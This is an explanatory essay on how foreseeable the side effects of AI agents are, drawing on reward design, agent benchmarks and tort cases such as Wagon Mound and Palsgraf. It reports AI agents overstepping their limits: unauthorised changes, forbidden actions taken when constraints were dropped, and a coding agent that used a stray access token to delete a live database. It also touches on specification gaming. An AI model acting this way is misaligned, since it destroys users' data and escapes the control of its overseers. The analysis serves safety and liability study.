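# Foreseeability of side effects from the incentives, tools and environments of AI agents

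## What an AI agent's side effects are and where they come from

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run cloud servers, usually with a large language model choosing each step. Agents sometimes make changes nobody asked for, such as deleting data, messaging the wrong people or altering records outside their task. Researchers call these changes side effects. How far developers could have foreseen them matters in deciding how agents should be built and who should be responsible for the damage.

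Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and finds that all of them include some autonomy, some causal effect on the surroundings and some goal. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that agents use tools as needed.

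Current AI agents divide the work between two parts. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, describes a language model that turns the user's goal into a plan, and an "action layer" of software that carries out the plan through files, programs and online services. The user delegates the choice of method as well as the work. For example, someone who asks for a cheap flight does not list the pages to click or the offers to decline.

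### Rewards and proxies

Developers shape an agent's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent. At each step *t*, the agent receives a description of the current state, Sₜ, and picks an action, Aₜ. The environment returns a new state, Sₜ₊₁, and a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁. Training makes actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise designers to specify what they want the agent to achieve, not how. This is sensible because a designer who already knew every step would have little need for a learning agent. But it leaves the agent to find its own method, and the side effects depend on which method it finds.

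An agent's objective is whatever developers train or score it on, or users tell it to achieve, as actually written or measured. This is rarely the same as what the designer wants. The designer of a coding agent wants programs that work, but the objective is usually that a set of tests passes. Passing the tests is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for working programs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on training coding agents, argues that every automatic check is "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself". An agent can satisfy a proxy as written and still defeat its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming, but side effects also occur when the agent does exactly the task its designer had in mind.

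A sample program in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes such a reward. It copies the agent's code and a file of tests into a temporary folder and runs the tests. It returns 1.0 if they all pass, and 0.0 if any fails or the run lasts longer than three seconds. Nothing else affects the score, so code that passed every test but also erased the user's photographs would still earn 1.0.

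An agent deployed in a company may no longer be learning from rewards. Its behaviour then depends on its instructions and on the habits it learned in training. Both count here as its incentives.

### Tools, environments and sandboxes

A tool is anything the agent can call to act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples ranging from a calculator to a full desktop. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's developer declare whether the tool changes anything, whether those changes are destructive or only additive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If the developer declares nothing, the tool counts as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and reaches outside systems.

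The agent's environment is everything it can observe or change while it works. This includes the inbox or folder the task is about, as well as shared services, other agents and any passwords left on the machine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different effects depending on its tools and surroundings. They sort environments into simulated ones, which operators can often reset; "mediated" ones, where a person stands between the system's output and the world; and physical ones, where changes may be permanent. A company's live cloud account fits none of these well, because it is entirely software but nobody can simply reset it, and an agent may be able to delete things in it without a person's involvement.

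A sandbox is a computing environment that its builders mean to seal off from other systems, so that mistakes stay inside. According to a comment in the sample program from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a production version needs a sandbox with resource limits and no open network. An environment may be called a sandbox even though the agent can reach systems outside it.

### The vase and the puddle

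A side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of what its designer or user wanted. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a cleaning robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose an agent earns ten points for a delivery and loses one for each second it takes. The direct route, which breaks a vase, takes six seconds and earns four points, while the route around the vase takes seven and earns three. Training settles on the direct route without any malfunction, because the agent gains a point by saving a second and loses none for breaking the vase.

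Amodei and colleagues argued that, in general, an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on the task. They expected this disruption to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may well reflect what people prefer. They also expected more disruption as environments grew more complex.

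A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list everything an agent could damage. One general remedy is to penalise change itself, by subtracting from the reward a distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the present state *sᵢ* and the starting state *s*₀. As the same paper points out, this robot would also resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. This comparison fails if the robot is carrying something heavy, because suddenly doing nothing would mean dropping it. Later researchers penalised agents for making states unreachable. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this work with current attempts to label tools by their effects.

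*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) puts more weight on gaps in the system's knowledge. Every agent works from an incomplete model of the world. A self-driving car that minimises travel time drives fast through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian, because its model does not represent splashing people as undesirable. The paper's seagull example distinguishes missing knowledge from a faulty objective more clearly. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for gulls that stood in the street and would not move. The objective was sound, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles a bird, and engineers later supplied it.

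Both accounts apply to agents built on language models. Such a model has been trained on enough text to write a good explanation of why companies need backups, but it may have no way of telling that the disk labelled vol-0417 is a backup.

Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that developers could anticipate some side effects and deal with them before release, but think it infeasible to anticipate them all. One of their examples of an effect that emerged only after deployment is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. This is a doubtful example of an unforeseeable effect, because many Koreans sleep on the floor and a company selling robot vacuums there could have found that out.

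Side effects need not be harmful. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes a flight-booking agent that also signs its user up for a credit card to get a better deal. The agent cannot tell from the request alone whether the user would welcome the card or object to a credit account they never asked for.

### Incentive, tool and environment

Most side effects come from a combination of the agent's incentives, tools and environment. The incentives determine which actions are rewarded, the tools determine what the agent can do, and the environment determines what those actions can affect. For the robot, the incentive is to save a second, the tool is a body heavy enough to knock over a vase, and the environment is a room with a vase on the direct route. The vase would probably survive if the designer stopped penalizing the robot for taking longer, padded the robot, or moved the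 vase to a shelf.

Experiments with language-model agents partly support this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 ordinary tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of what the user had authorised. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They also occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, where a check on task completion alone would have missed them. Many came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The test is strict in counting any action before a clarifying question as a violation. Excluding the ambiguous tasks reduces the 12.8% to 4.1%.

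Agents also overstepped more often when the target was connected to other items. They did so in 21 to 22% of runs when it belonged to a recurring series or a thread, or had related records in another program, compared with 9.4% when it stood more or less alone. This is a correlation, since the tasks differed in other ways as well. The test measured whether agents acted without permission, not whether they caused harm.

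Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) came closer to isolating causes in *The Missing Boundary*. They put five models through 1,200 simulated runs of routine office and technical work and varied three conditions: how urgent the goal was, whether a summary of earlier work had dropped the limits on what the agent was allowed to do, and whether a forbidden action was available. No violations occurred when the forbidden action was unavailable. When it was available, agents took it in 9.3% of runs if the limits had been kept and in 55% if they had been dropped. Urgency had little effect, raising the overall violation rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

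That last figure does not rule out the incentive as a source, because every run gave the agent a goal. The experimenters varied the pressure behind that goal but never removed it. Removing the limits also changes the incentive, in the sense used here, from "recover the service, but wait for the release owner's approval" to "recover the service", which is the same kind of objective as the box-moving robot's. On ten other kinds of task, restoring the limits cut violations from 62% to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available. The experiment cannot separate the tool's effect from the environment's, because one switch controlled both. It also covered only the easier half of the problem, limits that somebody had already thought to write down.

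Some side effects do not need all three sources. A robot that slips and scratches a wall gains nothing from the scratch. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test that gave agents the full functions of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine. If this was simply a blunder, the loss came from the agent's power to delete, and its incentive explains little more than why it was working there.

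Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes differently, into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors, meaning flaws in how the agent reads a situation and decides. They treat cognitive errors as the causes closest to the incident, but as products of the system and its context. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a reward function is part of the system but also encodes the task. Incentives, tools and environments overlap too. For example, a password left on a disk is part of the environment but becomes a tool once the agent uses it.

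### An invented example: the storage bill

Suppose a company has a cloud storage budget of $9,000 a month, and its bill has risen to $12,000. A manager tells an agent to bring the bill under budget and gives it credentials that can delete any volume (a virtual disk). The agent lists the volumes by monthly cost and by the date anyone last read them. Two large volumes together cost $3,400 a month, and nobody has read either for months. The agent deletes both, which destroys the only backups of the customer database. It then checks that the projected bill is now $8,600 and reports that the task is complete.

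The agent picked those volumes because of its incentive. Its objective was to lower a bill, which is a proxy for spending less without losing anything the company needs. Backups are large, expensive and unread until something breaks, so any ranking by cost and disuse will tend to put them near the top. The agent's tools turned this bad choice into a deletion. The same plan would have done no lasting harm if the agent's credentials had covered only test volumes, or if the delete command had waited two days. The environment made the harm serious, because the company had no other copy and nothing marked these volumes as backups.

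A similar case occurred in April 2026. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the hosting company. While fixing an unrelated problem, a customer's coding agent found a Railway access token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a live database volume. The token covered the customer's whole account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately and made the backups appear to be gone as well. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) names the customer as PocketOS and reports its complaint that the backups were stored on the same volume as the live data. Railway has since recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface. The agent had no savings target.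 Its incentive was to finish the repair, and deletion looked like a step towards that.

In the storage example, nobody meant to lose the backups or told the agent to delete them. Amodei and colleagues would have called the loss an accident, a word they used for unintended harm even when poor design had caused it. Yet before the agent started, the company could have known that the target made backups look like waste, that the credentials allowed any deletion and that there was only one set of copies. This raises the question of whether the loss was an accident or a failure to design for something predictable.

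## Accident, misuse and design failure

The loss of the backups was both a design failure and an accident in the sense used by Amodei and colleagues. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", their 2016 paper, traces accidents to designers who specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process, or make some other mistake in building the system. Many accidents in this sense are therefore also design failures, meaning harm resulting from a choice that a competent designer should have made differently with the knowledge available at the time.

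Elsewhere the same paper describes an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". A result can be unintended without being unexpected. A landlord who ignores a rotten staircase does not intend anyone to fall, but can hardly call a fall unexpected. Much of the later argument about the word "accident" comes from this difference.

### Accidents in policy

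Arnold and Toner (2021) brought the word "accident" to American policymakers in *AI Accidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They asked the US government to collect reports of AI accidents, much as it does for aviation, fund safety research and build a national platform for testing AI systems. They distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse and described three kinds. Failures of robustness occur when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. Failures of specification occur when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. Failures of assurance occur when nobody can adequately monitor or control a system while it runs.

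The brief illustrates these with invented accidents, some more surprising than others. In one, a developer trains and field-tests a skin cancer app mainly on people in northern Europe, then releases it to millions of Americans, and it misses cancers on dark skin. Anyone who looked at the training data could have predicted that. In another, driverless taxis brake whenever they pass a bus with Bruce Springsteen's face on it, because their software mistakes the poster for a pedestrian. A taxi company in 2021 could have read about even this unlikely-sounding problem, since Arnold and Toner based the scenario partly on a 2018 BBC story about a Chinese AI system that was fooled by a face in a bus advertisement.

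Their chip factory example is a harder case. Managers tell a program to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The program uses a mechanical flaw that nobody knew about to overheat and wreck the machines that make the chips. The packaging line then has no outages because there is nothing to package.

Arnold and Toner count all of these as accidents. They note that some accidents seem obvious only in retrospect, while in other cases "known risks are brushed aside, or obvious fixes go unmade". But they distinguish their three kinds of failure by what went wrong in the system, regardless of what its developers knew.

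### Structure as a third category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that accident and misuse are too few categories. Both focus on the last step before the harm and on one person whose behaviour might have been changed: a malicious user who could have been denied access to the technology, or an engineer who could have taken more care. They added a structural perspective for situations in which changing one party's behaviour would barely change the risk. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

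Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example is a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigations later showed that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They write that the engineers feared sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

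*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) adds that the Uber car's human operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review how operators behaved on the road but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, and named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. The paper compares this crash with a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, in which the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Investigators of the Tesla crash stressed the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and Tesla's poor method of checking that drivers were paying attention. Both products were in effect still being tested on public roads, so occasional failures were foreseeable, but the companies lacked adequate safeguards for them.

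Competitive pressure helps explain why Uber's engineers took the risk, but the risk was not hard to see, since they had turned off the brake on purpose. The crash was an accident in that nobody wanted it, and it had structural causes, but the investigators still found that Uber had neglected its own safety procedures.

### Krueger's objection

The machine learning researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse does harm. Krueger was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), such as human extinction, but the objection also applies to smaller harms such as deleted files. Krueger expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently by default, as they would any technology that can seriously harm other people, unless regulation stopped them. In Krueger's view, calling the result an accident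 absolves companies that should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did know. "Failing to predict the particular failure mode encountered is no excuse," Krueger wrote. Krueger also objected to "misuse", because it suggests that somebody intended harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people may accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

Many commenters on Krueger's post denied that the word "accident" absolves anyone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a driver who shuts their eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. Few people would take "accidentally" as an excuse. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident also assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to keep the word because newcomers tend to assume that worries about AI are about villains,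 and the word helps them understand that a system may do something its makers never wanted.

Rob Bensinger likewise based the distinction on what developers intended. He disliked substitutes such as "recklessness risk" because researchers who don't feel reckless may conclude that the warning is for somebody else. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that "accident" can even invite blame when a company has put a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that people would see more careful developers as the whole solution and overlook the incentives that make developers careless.

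Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, pointing out that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" and that a child who breaks a vase says "it was an accident" to escape blame. Byrnes replied that the parents would probably say "you should have been more careful", which accepts that it was an accident and still blames the child.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about what "accident" means in ordinary English. Girasek's *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?* reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. Between 56% and 89% of respondents regarded events that cause injuries as preventable, even though the researchers called them "accidents". These studies did not concern AI, and an event can be preventable without anyone being to blame, but the results suggest that calling an event an accident does not rule out fault. Even *Clarifications about structural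 risk from AI*, which Krueger recommends as a primer, defines accident risks simply as risks from systems "behaving in unintended ways".

Krueger also claimed that people discussing AI often use "accident" as if it meant that nobody foresaw the result, or that nobody could have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contains an example of this confusion, though one example cannot show how common it is. The paper defines accidents as harm that happens although developers have good intentions and are "following reasonable safety practices". Two paragraphs later, it criticizes AI development for often following the motto "move fast and break things" instead of the safety norms of high-stakes industries. If this criticism is right, many of the failures the paper discusses are not accidents by its own definition.

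Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to using accident and misuse as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that the dichotomy was a poor one for existential risk. Sebastian Farquhar read Krueger as pointing out that neither word covers harm that people cause negligently, without intending it. This seems to be the part of the objection that still holds, because "accident" can convey that nobody wanted the harm but not whether somebody should have foreseen it.

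Shah and Farquhar later co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and has no category called "accident". In this scheme, a system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It has made a mistake if it did not know that its actions would cause the harm, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

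The scheme groups risks by the remedies they call for, which depend partly on what the AI system knew. The storage agent's deletion would be a mistake if the agent took the volumes for junk, and misalignment if it recognised them as backups. This classification does not settle who was at fault, since in either case the company may or may not have had good reason to expect the deletion.

### From intent to pure accident

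Criminal law has a finer scale for what a person knew, and Krueger's post includes a slide adapted from it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains the hierarchy, and the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adapted, gives exact definitions. People act purposely when causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that the result is "practically certain". They are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if they should be aware of such a risk and are not. Recklessness and negligence also require conduct that falls grossly short of what the law expects. Accident in the strict sense ranks below negligence and means harm that nobody intended and that reasonable care would not have prevented.

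Acting knowingly includes causing a known side effect, which English lawyers call oblique intent. Ashton's example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not aim to kill the passengers but knows their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. Krueger had this sort of case in mind when replying to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

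The scale is useful even if nobody prosecutes an engineer over a storage bill. In each version below, the agent deletes the same two volumes and the company loses its only backups. The versions differ only in the state of mind of the engineer who set up the agent and gave it its credentials.

| Grade | The engineer's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the backups gone and uses the savings target as cover |
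| Known side effect | Wants only the savings, but knows that these volumes are the sole backups and that the agent is practically certain to delete them |
| Recklessness | Knows that the agent deletes large, unread volumes and that some may be backups, and starts it without checking |
| Negligence | Never thinks about backups, though a competent engineer would have |
| Pure accident | Has checked a reliable inventory, which wrongly lists both volumes as spare copies |

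The original story fits negligence if the engineer didn't think about backups, and recklessness if they did but carried on anyway. Intent is the only grade that requires changing what the engineer wants as well as what they know.

A loss is harder to classify as a pure accident than the table suggests. The faulty inventory explains why the engineer thought the two volumes were safe to delete, but not why the agent needed the power to delete any volume immediately. Inventories contain mistakes, and an engineer can require a two-day delay before deletion without knowing which entry is wrong. The loss would probably be a pure accident only if the engineer had taken some such precaution and it had failed for a reason nobody could reasonably have expected.

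Knowing about a side effect also doesn't always make it a design failure. Ashton mentions a patient who expects a tooth extraction to hurt but has it anyway to prevent worse toothache later. A company might similarly accept that its agent will occasionally delete a file that somebody then has to restore. Whether that is bad design depends on how much harm the mistakes do and how hard they would be to avoid.

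Ashton observes that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone, and that small chances add up when a machine repeats an action. If each run of an agent has an independent probability *p* of causing some harm, the probability of at least one harmful run in *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 0.5% chance per run, that is about 63% over 200 runs and over 99% over 1,000. A developer could therefore be reckless to ignore a failure even if it is rare in any one run.

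### Anticipating harm from agents

How much a developer should have known depends partly on the kind of system they built. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers and researchers should anticipate harm from agents instead of waiting to react to it. The paper concerns systems that, like the storage agent, receive a goal, choose their own method and act without a person in between.

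Chan and colleagues reject the view that developers fully control what such systems do, but insist that a system's agency does not reduce people's responsibility. To explain how both can be true, they compare developers to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. An employer does not control everything an employee does, but decides whom to hire and which keys to give them. Similarly, a developer who cannot predict an agent's next step still has a say in its objective and credentials.

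They also explain why companies want agents whose methods are unpredictable. An agent free to choose its method can search a wider range of solutions and may find a more efficient one than a person would. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, which seemed confusing at the time. A company that advertises its agent's ability to find methods nobody has thought of has little reason to be surprised when one of them is harmful.

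This is a good argument for looking ahead, but it does not show how much developers would foresee if they did. Many of the harms that Chan and colleagues discuss are slow and social, such as those of a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. A developer could anticipate that agents may have such effects without foreseeing that one will delete a particular company's backups.

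### The argument in four premises

We can now argue more precisely that an agent's side effects should be treated as design failures. Here, "deployer" means whoever puts the agent to work, such as the company with the storage bill.

1. Agents pursuing a measured objective tend to take unintended routes where these pay.
2. The open routes depend on tools and surroundings that developers or deployers chose or could inspect.
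3. So a competent developer could foresee this type of effect.
4. An affordable precaution would have prevented or contained it.

The effect is therefore a design failure. This last step assumes that people should take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee, an idea also found in the law of negligence. The effect may still be an accident in the broad sense that nobody intended it. The storage bill fits all four premises, but it isn't evidence for them, because an invented example can be made to fit any premises. Each premise is open to serious doubt.

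Premise 1 covers only the side effects that bring an agent closer to its objective. It leaves out cases like the power-grid agent described by Shah and colleagues, which gains nothing by burning out a transmission line. If most harm comes from ignorance or mistakes, a developer who studies the agent's incentives will learn little about where to expect that harm.

The trouble with premise 2 is that an agent's tools and surroundings rarely belong to one party. In the PocketOS case, the access token was on the customer's machine, the hosting company Railway owned the interface, and a third company had made the model. Each could inspect only part of the route to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural argument adds to the difficulty, because a developer who holds back a risky feature may lose customers to one who does not, leaving the overall risk much the same.

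Critics are likely to object most strongly to premise 3. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that agency may emerge as models improve, without anyone designing it in, and that some abilities appear only at a certain scale, so testing a small model may reveal little about how a larger one will behave. Arnold and Toner argue that modern systems have too many possible behaviours to test them all, and the sociologist Charles Perrow held that some "normal accidents" are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. A defender can reply that the developer needs to foresee only the type of effect. But if the type is as broad as "the agent may damage something", foreseeing it gives an engineer very little to act on.

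As for premise 4, a precaution looks easy to take once everyone knows which one was missing. Beforehand, there may be too many possible disruptions for the developer to identify and penalise each one, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out with their vase example. A general precaution, such as asking a person to approve every risky action, avoids the need for a list but takes up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Companies buy agents largely because they need less supervision, so few companies may be willing to buy the safest design.

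## What it means for an effect to be foreseeable

Premise 3 is hard to assess without a definition of "foreseeable". An effect is foreseeable if a competent person in the developer's position would have recognised it beforehand as a real possibility, using what they knew or could reasonably have found out. The actual developer need not have thought of it.

An engineer who never thinks about backups has neither foreseen nor intended their loss, but the loss may still be foreseeable. A foreseeable effect doesn't have to be probable. Most houses will not burn down this year, but buying a smoke alarm is still sensible. However, an effect isn't foreseeable just because somebody could imagine it. A former employee might have swapped the labels on two storage volumes the night before the agent started work. Unless there is some reason to suspect this, it doesn't count as foreseeable, because an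 engineer who guarded against every such possibility would never finish the work.

People can accept this definition and still disagree about who should have foreseen the effect, when, and how likely it had to be, but the most troublesome question is how precisely to describe the effect.

### Four descriptions of one loss

Each row below accurately describes the loss of the backups in the storage example.

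| Description | Foreseeable before the agent started? | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Some data may be lost | Yes, as with almost any software | Nothing in particular |
| An agent told to cut storage costs may delete data that is valuable but rarely read | Yes, from the savings target and the credentials | Delay every deletion, or have a person approve it |
| The agent may delete the only backups of the customer database | Yes, if somebody checks where the backups are | Copy the backups elsewhere, or put them out of the agent's reach |
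| The agent will delete volume vol-0417 at 14:07 on Tuesday 3 March | No | Block that command |

The company's critics will prefer one of the upper rows, and its lawyers will prefer the bottom one. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects the same dispute in American lawsuits over injuries caused by AI agents. Plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, while developers will point to the particular chain of events and call it too remote or novel.

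Probability cannot settle whether an effect is foreseeable, because it also depends on how the effect is described. Every event that fits a lower row also fits the rows above it, so if *A*₁ is the event in the top row and *A*₄ the event in the bottom row, then *P*(*A*₁) ≥ *P*(*A*₂) ≥ *P*(*A*₃) ≥ *P*(*A*₄). If we call an effect foreseeable when its probability exceeds some threshold, anyone who can choose the description can get almost any harm over the threshold by describing it broadly, or under it by adding details.

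The bottom row describes a path, the particular sequence of events that led to the harm. The other rows describe types of harm, from very broad to fairly narrow. The type of harm can be foreseeable even when the path is not, and judges have long had to decide which of the two matters.

### Type and path in four court cases

*Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords case, concerned an accident at an open manhole in Edinburgh. One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen went for tea and left the manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded, flames shot up thirty feet, and the boy fell in and was severely burned.

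Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords accepted the same account of the accident but described it differently, and reversed the decision. The workmen could have foreseen that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, and Lord Guest regarded the explosion as one way that could happen. Only the type of accident had to be foreseeable, not the sequence of events that led to it.

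In *United Novelty v Daniels*, decided by the Supreme Court of Mississippi in 1949, a machinist was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in an eight-by-ten-foot room with an open-flame gas heater. According to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, gasoline soaked a rat hiding in the machine, the rat ran towards the heater, and the resulting explosion killed the machinist. The employer argued that nobody could have foreseen the rat. The court ruled for the machinist's family because the employer was negligent in having gasoline near an open flame, and whatever set it off was "incidental".

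Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case* suggests that the judges did not believe there was a rat, since anyone close enough to see it would probably have died. On this reading, the employer lost because it had failed to warn the machinist about gasoline or enforce its own rule against using it. Whether or not the judges believed in the rat, the family did not have to show that anyone could have foreseen it.

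The type of harm itself was unforeseeable in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), a Privy Council case usually called The Wagon Mound (No. 1). In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it spread to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. Two days later, molten metal from the welding set fire to cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The burning waste ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

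The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did. Under an older English rule, that foreseeable harm would have made them liable for the fire too, because the fire resulted directly from their carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The fire damage was not, so the wharf's owners lost their claim in negligence.

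*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) added the question of who was in danger. Two railway guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel, wrapped in newspaper, contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. She lost her case because, Chief Judge Cardozo held, nothing about the parcel had suggested danger to somebody standing so far away. Quoting an earlier ruling, he wrote that a defendant need not have notice of "the particular method in which an accident would occur", but the guards did have to be able to foresee some danger to people in Palsgraf's position.

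Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that a careless act wrongs everyone it injures, and that courts decide where to stop tracing its consequences as a matter of "practical politics". Prosser's *Palsgraf Revisited* (1953) counts thirteen judges who heard the case at its various stages, seven of whom would have let the jury decide for Palsgraf.

### What fixes the level of description

None of these courts required the victim to show that the path to the harm was foreseeable. Under their approach, it is therefore irrelevant for developers to argue that nobody could have predicted their agent's exact sequence of commands. But there must still be a limit on how broadly the type of harm is described, since in the Sydney case "damage to the wharf" was foreseeable and "damage to the wharf by fire" was not.

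In the manhole case, Lord Pearce borrowed a phrase to describe the boy's injury, which he said was "within the risk created by the negligence". A harm is within that risk if it is an example of the danger that made the neglected precaution necessary. The workmen should have guarded the manhole because a child might fall in or get burned, and the boy fell in and was burned. The machinist's employer should have kept gasoline away from the flame because it might explode. As far as anyone could have known in Sydney, the reason not to spill oil was the mess. The guards at the railway station had reason to worry about the passenger and the parcel, but not about a woman at the far end of the platform.

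The company with the storage bill should have delayed deletions because the agent might delete something valuable by mistake, as happened with the backups. "Some data may be lost" is too broad to identify this precaution, and the exact command is needlessly narrow, since the delay would have worked for any volume. The useful descriptions are therefore in the middle of the table, where they are just specific enough to identify a precaution.

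Suppose instead that deleting the volumes had triggered an unknown fault at the cloud provider and wiped another customer's disk. The company would still have been careless about deletions, but for ignoring other dangers, so the loss would be more like the fire in Sydney than the burns in Edinburgh.

This method is circular if the critic thinks of the precaution only after the event. Anyone who has heard about the manhole can recommend keeping paraffin lamps away from deep holes in case of explosions. The critic needs independent evidence that people had reason to take the precaution beforehand. Deciding when a distinction between dangers is too fine also takes some judgement. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding "too fine to warrant acceptance", but gave no general rule. One practical guide is how much care each danger would justify. A risk of burning a child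 already justifies posting a watchman, and the possibility of an explosion justifies little extra care. A risk of dirty slipways justifies much less care than a risk of burning down a wharf.

Abungu argues that in states where foreseeability helps decide whether a developer owes anyone a duty of care, judges should treat physical injury from an autonomous agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable, because developers have made their agents unpredictable by choosing performance over interpretability. Under this approach, a developer could not escape a claim at the outset merely because its agent did something odd. But the approach cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because almost any injury an agent causes would count as foreseeable. Abungu leaves that distinction to later stages of the case, where juries would still look closely at the facts.

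### Foreseeable by whom and when

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, rather than what the actual developer or a typical one would have. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that the reasonable person in American law is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. A developer therefore cannot defend giving an agent sweeping credentials just by showing that most other developers do the same.

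Acting on your own best judgement isn't a defence either. Rane cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack on the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's cottages. The court judged the man by what a prudent man would have done, whether or not he had used his own best judgement.

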